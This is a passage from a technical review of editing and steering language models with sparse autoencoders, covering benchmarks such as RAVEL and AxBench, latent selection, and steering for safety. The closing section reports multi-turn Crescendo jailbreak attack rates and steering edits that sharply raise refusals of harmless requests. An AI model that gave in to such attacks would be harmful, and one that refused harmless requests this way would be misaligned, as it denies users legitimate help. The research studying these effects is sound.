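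This is one of the better demonstrations of a useful edit, because the person knew which cue to remove and could recognise the latents that carried it. The test was also favourable, because the classifier had to choose a profession rather than write text, so the score would not have reflected any damage to the model's other abilities.

### Spurious correlation removal

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned this experiment into an automatic test for SAEs, called spurious correlation removal (SCR). In one case, they train a linear classifier on male professors and female nurses. They train a second classifier to detect gender, use it to rank the SAE's latents, and switch off the top ones. They then test the first classifier on all four combinations of gender and profession. The score is

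$$\mathrm{SCR} = \frac{A_{edited} - A_{biased}}{A_{oracle} - A_{biased}}$$

where $A_{biased}$ and $A_{edited}$ are the classifier's accuracy before and after the edit, and $A_{oracle}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended task. If the biased classifier gets 60% right, the edit raises this to 72%, and the oracle gets 95%, the score is 12/35, or 0.34. A negative score means that the edit made the classifier worse.

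In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The score was 0.174 with 10 latents switched off and 0.351 with 500, so even the larger edit achieved only about a third of the possible improvement.

### Targeted probe perturbation

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the test to several classes. Karvonen and colleagues train a separate classifier for each of five professions, such as dentist and architect. They switch off the latents most relevant to dentists and check whether only the dentist classifier gets worse. They repeat this for every profession. If $D_{ij}$ is the fall in accuracy of classifier *j* after they switch off the latents for class *i*, the score is

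$$\mathrm{TPP} = \mathrm{mean}_{i=j}\,D_{ij} - \mathrm{mean}_{i\neq j}\,D_{ij}$$

For example, if an edit lowers the matching classifier's accuracy by 25 percentage points and the other classifiers' accuracy by 2, it contributes 0.23 to the score. For the same Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin measured a score of 0.094 with 50 latents switched off and 0.345 with 500.

Both tests keep the reconstruction error. Neither runs the rest of the language model after the edit, so they show whether a classifier can still detect a concept in the edited activation, but not whether the model's behaviour changes. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) introduced the tests to compare SAEs with one another, not to find the best way to remove a concept.

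SCR and TPP scores are unreliable even for comparing SAEs. Chanin generated artificial activations from 16,384 known directions and built a perfect SAE for the 4,096 most common ones. With 10 latents switched off, this SAE had a lower SCR score than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. With 500 switched off, SAEs whose directions better matched the true ones tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.64). TPP scores with 10 latents switched off had almost no correlation with how well the directions matched. On Gemma-2-2B, both SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on when measured with 500 latents switched off.

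Chanin advises against using either test. This also weakens the evidence that end-to-end fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation affect how well SAEs remove a misleading cue, because Karvonen and Chen et al. use this type of score in their comparisons.

### RAVEL

Jing Huang and colleagues introduced RAVEL, the test of changing one fact at a time, in 2024. An edit might, for example, aim to make the model answer that Paris is in Japan but that people there still speak French. Karvonen and colleagues adapted it for SAEs as follows:

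1. Run the model on a sentence about Paris and another about Tokyo, and encode the last token of each city's name.
2. Use labelled examples to learn which latents to copy for each attribute. Training rewards changing the chosen attribute and leaving the others alone.
3. Copy those latents' values from Tokyo into the code for Paris, decode, and put the result into the model.
4. Check the model's answers on examples not used in training.

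The "cause" score measures how often the chosen attribute changes as intended, the "isolation" score measures how often the other attributes stay the same, and the final score is the average of the two. The tests cover the country, continent and language of cities, and the birth country, field and gender of Nobel laureates.

Unlike the two classifier tests, RAVEL runs the edited model and fully replaces its activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions. Karvonen and colleagues found that adding the reconstruction error back often lowered the score by about 0.02, probably because the error still contains information about Paris.

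An edit that does nothing leaves every attribute unchanged, so it should score about 0 for cause and 1 for isolation. Copying Tokyo's entire activation should score about 1 for cause and 0 for isolation. Both edits average about 0.5, so a useful method has to score higher than that. The supervised ceiling is 0.87, from a method that learns its own directions from labelled examples.

### Comparison with random directions

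Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether RAVEL scores depend on what an SAE has learned. They trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted versions. The first froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, and the second froze the encoder weights at theirs. The third let each decoder direction move, but only while its cosine similarity with its starting value stayed at or above 0.8.

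The table compares their results with those of other SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained one of those other SAEs on activations rescaled to have equal variance in every direction.

| Source of the latents or directions | RAVEL score |
|---|---|
| Directions learned from labels (Karvonen and colleagues) | 0.87 |
| SAE with decoder directions kept near their random start (Korznikov and colleagues) | up to 0.78 |
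| Fully trained SAE (Korznikov and colleagues) | 0.72–0.74 |
| SAE trained on rescaled activations (*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*) | 0.717 |
| Gemma Scope SAE (Chanin) | 0.706 |
| SAE with random encoder weights (Korznikov and colleagues) | 0.63 |
| SAE with random decoder directions (Korznikov and colleagues) | 0.57–0.62 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that RAVEL cannot distinguish learned directions from random ones. This conclusion is too strong for the fully random decoder, which scored at least 0.1 lower than the trained SAE. It rests mainly on the version with limited movement, whose directions can still learn a lot. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction at right angles to that start. This version's high score may therefore mean that SAEs need to learn less than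 people assume, not that they learn nothing.

Random directions still score above 0.5, probably because RAVEL uses 7,000 labelled examples to choose which of tens of thousands of latents to copy. With that many latents, some combination will roughly separate country from language. In the indirect-object test, which allowed changes to only a few latents, random directions did much worse than learned ones. A high RAVEL score is therefore evidence that a well-chosen set of latents can make the edit, but only weak evidence that any single latent represents a country.

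Among the SAE designs that Karvonen and colleagues compared, Matryoshka SAEs generally scored best on RAVEL when 40 to 200 latents were active. Their latents are arranged in nested groups, and training requires the smaller groups to reconstruct the activation on their own. This encourages the SAE to keep general concepts in separate latents. In other SAEs, a latent for words starting with S might be active on 95% of such words but inactive on the rest because more specific latents represent the first letter there, a defect called feature absorption. Switching off the S latent would then miss the remaining 5%.

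### Whether the effects of several edits add up

Many edits, including those in SHIFT and RAVEL, change several latents at once. The decoder adds their contributions, but the layers after it are nonlinear, so the combined effect on the model's output may differ from the sum of the separate effects. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measure this difference in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*.

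For each prompt, they take the 16 most active latents at one token and switch off random subsets of them, keeping the reconstruction error and the other latents. They record a number *g*(*S*) that describes the model's behaviour when only the latents in the subset *S* remain on, such as the logit difference between a correct and an incorrect verb. They then look for the best prediction of *g* that gives each latent a fixed effect. The SAE additivity residual is the share of the variance that this prediction misses:

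$$\mathrm{SAR}_1 = \frac{\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_S\Big[\big(g(S) - \theta_0 - \sum_{i \in S}\theta_i\big)^2\Big]}{\mathrm{Var}_S\,[g(S)]}$$

A residual of 0 means that the effects add up exactly. Suppose two latents do the same job, so that the logit difference is 2 if either or both are on and 0 if both are off. The best additive prediction starts at 0.5 and adds 1 for each latent that is on, which gives 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 2.5 for the four combinations. Each prediction is wrong by 0.5, so the mean squared error is 0.25. Dividing this by the variance of the logit difference, 0.75, gives a residual of one third. An experimenter who switched off one latent at a time would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that neither matters.

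Ma and colleagues tested six behaviours, including verb agreement, factual recall and the indirect-object task, in each of Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. At the main layer they studied in each model, the median residual ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so the sum of the individual effects explained about 92–98% of the variance.

#### Comparison with rotated directions

Low residuals might just mean that the later layers are nearly linear for edits of this size, regardless of their direction. To check, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 latents' contributions with random mixtures of them. The mixtures spanned the same space and had the same sum, so only how the activation was divided into parts changed.

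The SAE's own parts had a lower residual in all 18 comparisons. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the residual was 0.0218 with the SAE's parts and 0.1196 with the mixtures. Some of the other gaps were tiny. On the task of choosing the greater of two numbers, the same model's residuals were 0.0646 with the SAE's parts and 0.0656 with the mixtures. The SAE's parts make combined edits easier to predict, but how much easier varies greatly with the task.

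Additivity also depends on the layer. For a simple copying task in Mistral-7B, the residual fell from 0.177 at layer 8 to 0.020 at layer 24. Random mixtures usually followed the same trend, so part of the fall is because fewer layers remain after the edit. Weaker edits were also more additive, since removing only half of each contribution lowered the residual in eight of nine cases.

Across six SAEs for Gemma-3 1B, prompts with a higher additivity residual had more errors in predicting whether a combination would raise or lower the score, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.43. Reconstruction error, measured as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), was only weakly correlated with these prediction errors (−0.11 to −0.01).

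#### Pairs of latents

A better prediction also includes an effect for each pair of latents. In the example with two redundant latents, subtracting 2 when both are on makes the prediction exact.

Ma and colleagues measured how well each method ranked new combinations using what they call rank fidelity, the rank correlation between predicted and actual results. When they switched off latents already active in a prompt, including pairwise effects raised average rank fidelity from 0.978 to 0.996. The improvement was small because individual effects already gave nearly the right order.

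Steering with several latents was much less predictable. The researchers took 16 latents, each from a different layer, that earlier work had selected to improve Llama-3.1 8B's answers on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. They added their decoder directions in 1,024 combinations and measured accuracy on 1,400 questions.

| Prediction from | Share of variance missed | Rank fidelity |
|---|---|---|
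| Individual effects | 0.642 | 0.587 |
| Individual effects and pairs | 0.389 | 0.779 |

Individual effects thus left 64% of the variance unexplained, compared with 2–8% in the earlier experiments. These effects are averages fitted to hundreds of combinations, so testing each latent separately and adding up the results would probably predict the combinations less well.

Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap. The steering edits add directions to the activation instead of removing parts already there, and an edit at layer 12 changes what the edits at later layers act on. Accuracy also changes in jumps, because a small shift in the logits either changes an answer or has no effect, so some of the measured interaction may come from how the test scores answers. The number of latents also mattered in a smaller experiment, where individual effects left 26% of the variance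 unexplained with six latents and 79% with 20.

Including pairs helped overall but made the ranking worse in four of the 14 subjects. The largest fall was in law, from 0.506 to 0.416. The model with pairs fits 137 parameters, and each subject had only 100 questions, so it may have fitted noise. In practice, measuring the final combination directly is safer than relying on either prediction.

### From controlled tasks to open-ended text

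None of these experiments tests whether an edit that works on a controlled task also works when the model writes freely, and there are good reasons to expect a weaker result there.

In a controlled task, the experimenter can choose the size of the edit by copying a latent's value from another sentence, such as one about Tokyo, so the value is one the model produces in normal use. Someone who wants a more cheerful or more cautious answer usually has no matching sentence to copy from and must choose the strength by trial and error. The controlled edits also apply to one token and often affect one predicted word, whereas steering a long answer repeats the edit hundreds of times.

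The scores also count only the side effects that the experimenter thought to test. RAVEL checks three attributes of each city, so an edit that also changed the model's answers about the population of Paris would not get a lower score. For some questions, the right answer is a matter of convention. If Paris were in Japan, it would be in Asia, but RAVEL counts a change of continent as a mistake when the edit targets the country. A long answer about Paris would involve many such facts, and nobody could list in advance which of them should change.

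In the indirect-object experiments, the SAEs that came close to the ceiling were trained on sentences from the same template. General-purpose SAEs, which open-ended use requires, did much worse. Editing is therefore most likely to succeed outside the laboratory in narrow cases like SHIFT, where the unwanted cue is known, a person can inspect the latents, and the output is a choice between a few labels.

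An edit that is imprecise on a controlled task can still visibly change free text. Replacing one name with another requires the edit to remove the old name, add the new one and leave the rest of the sentence alone, whereas making a model talk about a bridge requires only a large enough change to the activations in roughly the right direction. Open-ended benchmarks that give credit for the presence of a concept can therefore give a high score to an edit that would fail RAVEL.

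## Open-ended generation compared with prompting, steering vectors and fine-tuning

When a model writes freely, there is no single correct output to compare its text with. Researchers therefore usually pick a concept, such as baseball or the colour pink, steer the model towards it, and have another language model judge the result. A good edit brings in the concept while the text still answers the user's request and reads well. SAE edits compete here with several other methods:

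- Prompting adds a written instruction, such as one to mention baseball in every answer.
- A difference-of-means steering vector is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. The experimenter adds a multiple of it to the activation.
- ReFT-r1 learns a single direction from labelled examples. Training adjusts the direction so that it both detects the concept and makes answers containing it more likely.
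- LoRA, the low-rank change to the weights described earlier, fine-tunes the model on answers that contain the concept.
- The logit lens multiplies an activation by the matrix that the model uses to score next tokens. An experimenter can raise one token's score and convert the scores back into an activation.

### A benchmark with 500 concepts per layer

*AxBench*, released in January 2025, takes its concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEs and machine-written labels for their latents. Each concept therefore has a latent that is supposed to represent it. *AxBench* uses the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

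For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that contain it, and the model to be steered supplied 72 ordinary answers. The supervised methods learn from these examples, while the basic SAE method uses only the Neuronpedia label. The SAE edit adds to the model's activations. Each method steers the model's answers to ten user requests at 14 strengths. Answers to five of the requests determine the best strength for that concept, and answers to the other five determine the score.

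An answer's score is the harmonic mean of the judge's 0–2 ratings for the concept (*c*), the instruction (*i*) and fluency (*f*):

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. In one example from Jørgensen and Hansen's experiments, a model with a latent for alcohol turned up translated "good evening" into French correctly and then warned the user about excessive drinking. The ratings were 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score was 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. With a latent for China turned up, the model was asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and described the sights of Beijing. The ratings were 2, 0 and 1, so the score was 0, although their ordinary average is 1.

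Louapre (2025) points out in *The Eiffel Tower Llama* that an answer can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. A low average therefore mostly reflects how many answers fail completely. The SAE method averaged 0.165, so at least 83% of its answers must have scored zero.

The table gives the steering scores for the two layers of each model, separated by a slash. The last column gives the AUROC from a separate test of how well each method detects the concept in a text. AUROC is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher detection score than a text without it.

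| Method | Average | Gemma-2-2B, layers 10 / 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layers 20 / 31 | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 / 0.731 | 1.075 / 1.072 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (trained low-rank edit of activations) | 0.741 | 0.701 / 0.722 | 0.777 / 0.764 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.676 | 0.637 / 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 / 0.641 | 0.602 / 0.580 | – |
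| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 / 0.509 | 0.630 / 0.401 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.297 / 0.178 | 0.322 / 0.158 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.177 / 0.151 | 0.191 / 0.140 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled texts | 0.157 | 0.166 / 0.132 | 0.186 / 0.143 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.095 / 0.091 | 0.108 / 0.099 | 0.940 |

Prompting performed best by a wide margin and was the only method that improved much in the larger model. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison somewhat unfair because the models were trained to follow written instructions. That helps explain the result, but it gives someone who just wants the model to mention baseball no reason to avoid prompting.

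Difference-of-means vectors beat SAE latents in 59% of comparisons on average and in only 52% at layer 31 (counting a tie as half a win). Both methods did much worse than those that train directly on the desired answers.

A latent chosen by its Neuronpedia label was a poor detector of the concept, so many labels must describe their latents badly. *AxBench* acknowledges this and adds that the labels often name particular words rather than broader ideas. Using the labelled texts to find the best detector among the SAE's latents raised detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, but slightly lowered the steering score. The linear probe was also an excellent detector but steered worse than the SAE, so a direction that reliably detects a concept can be a poor one for making the model write about it.

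### Editing through the vocabulary

Bhalla and colleagues also found that prompting beats editing activations. They treat SAEs, the logit lens and probes as versions of one procedure, in which the experimenter encodes an activation, edits the code and decodes it again. The logit lens had no decoder, so they gave it one. If *U* is the matrix that turns an activation into token scores, the two steps are

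$$z = Ux, \qquad x' = U^{+}z'$$

where $U^{+}$ is an approximate inverse of *U*. They also tested the tuned lens, which first applies a trained correction to the activation.

The main test used ten concepts that a word or phrase can name, including chess, coffee, snow and San Francisco. An edit succeeded if the word appeared in the 30 tokens the model wrote. The logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60%, while keeping the text nearly as coherent as usual. SAEs, probes and steering vectors damaged the text more at the same success rate. Prompting gave the best combination of success and coherence in models that could follow instructions.

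The comparison puts SAEs at some disadvantage, because Bhalla and colleagues used full replacement for them but simply added the probe and steering vectors to the activation. Only the SAE edits therefore lose the reconstruction error described in earlier sections. (The lenses also decode their edits, but there are far more tokens than entries in an activation, so an exact inverse would lose nothing.)

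Reconstruction error makes SAE edits larger, but it probably does not explain most of the gap. In one example from Gemma-2-2B, an SAE edit towards yoga moved the activation by 0.9 times its length, compared with 0.6 for the logit lens. The average reconstruction error for that SAE was 0.38. If the error was at right angles to the intended change, removing it would shrink the edit only to √(0.9² − 0.38²), or about 0.82. Replacing activations with unedited reconstructions also left the text about as coherent as usual.

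The success measure favours the lenses more clearly, because they raise the score of the exact word being tested for, whereas an SAE latent may stand for something slightly different. Bhalla and colleagues found that a latent labelled as references to coffee sometimes responded to beans and coffee beans, so strengthening it did not always produce the word "coffee".

They also tried three broader concepts: religion, female-gendered language and French. Prompting generally did best again, especially for French. The logit lens could not handle French because no small set of tokens represents it. SAE edits often made the text repetitive or false, as in one answer that described the piano as "actually a Christian Muslim".

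SAE edits were nearly at right angles to the lens edits, even when both succeeded, and were closer to steering vectors and probes. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that these three methods mostly pick up information about the text so far, while the lenses pick up what the model is about to write.

### Latents that detect and latents that produce

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) use this distinction to choose latents. They apply the logit lens to each latent's decoder direction and list the 20 tokens with the highest logits. A latent's input score is the fraction of its top-activating tokens that also appear on this list.

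The output score measures whether the latent makes the model produce those tokens. Arad and colleagues run the model on the neutral opening "In my experience," and raise the latent by ten times the largest latent value. They then find the listed token that ranks highest in the model's predictions. If its rank is *r*, its probability is *p* and the vocabulary has *V* tokens, they compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p, \qquad \text{output score} = P_{edited} - P_{unedited}$$

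In practice, the score is close to the probability of that token after the edit. The first factor lowers the score by only 1% for a token ranked 2,560th out of 256,000, and the unedited term is close to zero on a neutral prompt.

Few latents in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B have both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores are high mainly in the first half of the layers, and output scores mainly in the last third. One latent at layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Turning it up had no useful effect, and eventually the model started repeating "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent at layer 22 with an output score of 0.81 promotes the word "hair", and turning it up by the right amount produced a readable sentence about a girl's messy hair.

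Some latents score highly on both measures, but they often produce a word that tends to appear next to the concept. For example, steering with a latent whose top token was "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

Without selecting latents, steered texts of 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5–0.6 listed tokens. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to 1.1–1.4, while keeping random groups of the same size did not help. This test is partly circular because the same 20 listed tokens define both the output score and success, so Arad and colleagues also repeated the *AxBench* test on Gemma-2-9B. The table compares their results with the figures published in *AxBench*.

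| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, all latents, Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01, same source | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1, same source | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as published | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as published | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as published | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but much of it appears before they filter any latents. Filtering accounts for about 70% of the total rise at layer 20 and only 25% at layer 31. They suggest the rest may come from a different sample of user requests or from instability in the judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

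Their way of combining ratings is another likely cause. They average each rating over a concept's five answers and then take the harmonic mean, whereas *AxBench* takes the harmonic mean for each answer. Suppose one answer ignores the request and another ignores the concept, with ratings of (2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2). Both answers score 0 in *AxBench*, but averaging their ratings first gives (1, 1, 2), which has a harmonic mean of 1.2. This difference could raise SAE scores a lot without any change in the text.

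The filtered scores also leave out every concept whose latent failed the test, while the scores for LoRA and ReFT-r1 cover all 500 concepts. The output score is still useful for choosing between several candidate latents for a concept, since it takes about six seconds per latent and needs no labelled data. It doesn't help when the SAE has no good latent for the concept.

### Relabelling the latents

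Jørgensen and Hansen looked for better labels by matching latents to users' tags on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law. A latent counts as detecting a tag if it is active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. If *h* is the share of tagged posts that it detects and *m* is the share of other posts on which it gives a false alarm, the match score is

$$F = \frac{2h}{2h + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,m + (1-h)}$$

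They set π, the assumed frequency of the tag, to 0.001, which multiplies false alarms by 999. A latent that detects half the baseball posts and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of the others scores 0.40, while one that detects 90% but gives a false alarm on 1% scores 0.15. This heavy penalty on false alarms matters because many posts mention a subject in passing without having its tag. It favours a high threshold, which requires the latent to be active across much of a post.

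Jørgensen and Hansen then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs. With these labels, SAE steering of Gemma-2-9B came close to the published LoRA score in several forums, but stayed below prompting. On the concept rating alone, steering scored almost as high as prompting, so most of the remaining gap must come from answers that ignored the request or read badly. Jørgensen and Hansen call SAE steering a form of "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

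Several things differ between the three sets of SAE results:

| | *AxBench* | Arad and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of edit | Additive | Full replacement | Error-preserving clamp |
| Source of concepts | Neuronpedia labels | Neuronpedia labels | Users' tags |
| Latents tested | 500 per layer | Those that pass the output-score filter | Best 50 matches |
| Answers used to choose each strength | 5 | 5 | 15 |
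| Harmonic mean taken | For each answer | After averaging the ratings | For each answer |

*AxBench* describes choosing the strength separately for every concept, but Jørgensen and Hansen believe it used one strength for all latents and present their separate choice for each latent as an improvement. The more important difference may be how many answers each choice is based on. If most SAE answers score zero, five answers give little information about which strength is best.

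The tags are also easier concepts than many Neuronpedia labels. "Baseball" is simpler to write about, and to judge, than a machine-written description of a pattern in text. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, so part of the improvement does not come from SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from *AxBench*, where it was trained on the harder concepts, instead of training it on the tags. LoRA might also have done better on the easier concepts, which weakens the claim that SAEs nearly match it.

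Other comparisons by Jørgensen and Hansen provide better evidence that the choice of latent matters. With their Neuronpedia labels, 100 random latents scored much lower than the relabelled ones and broadly in line with *AxBench*. The latents chosen by the new method also steered better than random ones when both kept their original labels, an advantage that simpler labels cannot explain. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference, which suggests that a strict match with human tags already finds most of the useful latents.

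The judge adds some noise to all these scores. When a latent matched to the tag "training" was turned up, the model filled a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy" (muscle growth), and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. The judge also gave a code comment in Spanish 0 for "Spain". In a small trial, Danish students rated some answers more generously than the judge did, but there was no clear evidence that the judge favours one method.

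### One concept in Llama

Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with an SAE from the Llama Scope collection. Louapre had some success with the same model and a different SAE when trying to recreate Golden Gate Claude with the Eiffel Tower in place of the bridge. The edit used a latent at layer 15 whose highest recorded value was 4.77.

The right strength depended on the question. At a strength of 8, the model described itself as a large metal structure when asked who it was, but its ideas for starting a business hardly changed. At 11, it brought the Eiffel Tower into the business ideas but answered the question about itself with repetitive nonsense. Strengths above 20, about four times the latent's normal maximum, nearly always produced nonsense, although Anthropic's bridge latent had worked at ten times its own normal maximum.

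The best strength was about half the typical length of an activation at that layer. Clamping worked better than adding, the opposite of what *AxBench* found in Gemma. Using several Eiffel Tower latents at once hardly helped. A system prompt telling the model to mention the tower in every response still did better. These results concern a single concept, so they are weak evidence about which edit is generally better, but they show that the failure with Llama Scope does not extend to every SAE for the model.

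### Searching for latents with AI agents

Finding a good latent takes skilled work that AI agents might be able to do. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 20 concepts, including Portuguese, tax filing and reports of clinical symptoms. For each concept, an agent had to pick one of 131,072 latents in an SAE for Gemma-2-9B. It could write test texts and see which latents were active on them, but could not try steering the model.

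Tan and colleagues compared each choice with a latent chosen by experts. They measured how well the latent separated texts about the concept from other texts, including confusing ones such as English texts about Portugal. For steering, a language model rated how strongly each output expressed the concept, from 0 to 4. The steering score is

$$100 \times \max\left(0,\ \frac{T_{latent} - \max(T_{none},\,T_{random})}{4}\right)$$

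where *T* is the average rating with the latent's direction added, with no edit, or with a random direction of the same length added.

| | Best agent | Experts' latents |
|---|---|---|
| Separating texts | 92.91 (Kimi K3) | 98.92 |
| Steering | 31.47 (Grok 4.6) | 57.75 |

The agents nearly matched the experts at finding latents that detect a concept, but were far behind at finding latents that produce it. This fits the distinction between input and output scores, because the agents could observe only detection. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well they would do if they could also steer the model and read the results.

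Some of the models' experiments were careful. When looking for a latent about cats, Claude Opus 5 tested a promising candidate on "copycat" and "catalytic converter" and rejected it because it responded to both. In the search for Portuguese, however, it chose a latent that was more active on its English control sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81), and that latent had no steering effect. GPT-5.6 Sol found a latent that was only weakly active on Portuguese but scored 88.8 for steering, slightly better than the experts' latent at 85.0.

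Part of the gap between agents and experts may come from the strength of the edits. Tan and colleagues adjusted the strength for the agents' alternative latents to limit broken text, but kept it fixed for the experts' latents. The steering score doesn't penalise broken text or ignored instructions, which Tan and colleagues report separately. For property listings, Kimi K3 chose a broader latent than some other agents. The outputs expressed the concept more strongly, but the share of broken outputs rose from 32.5% to 52.5%.

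### Combining many latents

A single latent can miss part of a concept or bring in unrelated material. In 2024, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy proposed SAE-TS, which uses a linear approximation to reduce the side effects of steering with one latent. Later methods more often combine many latents into a single steering vector.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, call their version "steering target atoms". They collect pairs of good and bad answers, such as safe and unsafe ones, and compare each latent's average value and how often it is active in the two groups. They keep a latent only if both differences are large enough. In the main experiments, the thresholds were set at the top 35% on each measure. If $\Delta_i$ is the difference in average value for latent *i*, and *S* is the set of latents they keep, the steering vector is essentially

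$$v = \sum_{i \in S} \Delta_i\, d_i$$

Their printed formula also adds the decoder's constant bias, which has nothing to do with the difference between good and bad answers.

The main test was whether models avoid harmful output, including when users try to trick them. The table shows the average percentage of safe responses on two datasets. "Difference of means" is a steering vector made without an SAE from the same pairs of answers.

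| Model | No change | Better of two prompts | Difference of means | Target atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 60.0 | 63.2 | 79.9 | 83.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, chat | 83.9 | 88.6 | 95.1 | 97.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1 | 61.1 | 70.7 | 72.2 |

Prompting did worse here, although it did best in every comparison of writing about a concept. A safety instruction competes with a user's attempt to override it, and the base version of Gemma has little training in following instructions. Wang and colleagues also turned safety prompts into steering vectors by subtracting activations without the prompt from activations with it. The vectors protected the chat model better than the prompts did. With steering, the model also paid more attention to the harmful part of a request, which may be why it was harder to trick.

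Most of the advantage over prompting comes from steering itself rather than from the SAE. Wang and colleagues gave both steering vectors the same length, so the vectors in the last two columns differ only in direction. The plain vector beat the better prompt by 6.5 to 16.6 percentage points, and the SAE added another 1.5 to 3.6. With fewer than 32 pairs, the plain vector was slightly better than the SAE version on one of the datasets. Both methods also had some effect on general ability, which the next section covers.

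Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, examined how to choose the latents for such a vector. Methods usually rank latents by a statistic and keep the top ones. Adding latents beyond the first few hundred often did not help, and some made steering worse. In another test, Liu and colleagues kept the top 50 latents and drew 50 more at random from those ranked 50th to 150th. Some of these mixtures worked better than the top 100.

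An SAE often splits a concept into several similar latents, only some of which rank highly. Liu and colleagues therefore take the highest-ranked latents and add others with similar decoder directions, giving the less similar ones a lower weight. They tested this with four ranking methods on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B. The tasks were changing the sentiment of a text, making it less toxic, and controlling whether the model relies on its memory or on a document that contradicts it. Success rates rose in all 24 comparisons, but the median gain was only 1.2 percentage points and the largest was 4.5.

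The added latents can help only if the original ones are relevant. In Gemma-2-2B, the top five latents for reducing toxicity included some labelled as creativity in art and design, and as medical test results. Such latents can score highly on a statistic because they happen to differ between the examples, even if they have little to do with toxicity.

The statistic used to choose latents had a much larger effect than the added neighbours. For sentiment in Llama-2-7B, a plain difference-of-means vector succeeded 45.0% of the time. Choosing latents by the size and frequency of their activity, as Wang and colleagues do, raised this only to 45.1%, while choosing them by how much information their activity carries about the model's behaviour raised it to 65.6%. Even the better rule did not always help. On the task with contradictory documents in Gemma-2-2B, the plain vector succeeded 60.3% of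 the time, slightly more than all four SAE variants (58.5–59.8%).

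## Side effects on refusals, accuracy and other abilities

Steering can make a model worse at arithmetic or more likely to refuse harmless requests, even if it still writes fluently about the chosen concept. Benchmarks for open-ended steering mostly miss these changes because they score only the steered text. Researchers look for them by making a single edit and then testing the model on tasks unrelated to the edit's purpose.

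### Making Phi-3 Mini refuse more often

O'Brien and colleagues provide the most detailed example, an attempt to make Phi-3 Mini refuse more unsafe requests. They took the model's refusal of one obviously dangerous request and listed the 52 latents active on at least two of its tokens. They clamped each latent to 12 in turn and counted refusals on 250 prompts. A latent from an SAE at layer 6 raised refusals of unsafe prompts the most, so they used it in the main tests.

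Two of those tests count refusals of single requests. WildGuard contains safe and unsafe prompts, many of them worded to mislead the model. XSTest includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. In a third test, Crescendo, another language model tries to talk Phi-3 Mini into harmful output over up to ten turns. The remaining tests measure ability: MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that people often answer with a popular misconception) and GSM8K (school maths problems). For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues also tried a system prompt telling the model to be responsible and not generate harmful content.

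| | No edit | System prompt | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused, WildGuard | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Unsafe requests refused, XSTest | 90.5% | 96.5% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Safe requests refused, WildGuard | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Safe requests refused, XSTest | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| Successful Crescendo attacks | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
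| MMLU | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 67.2% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
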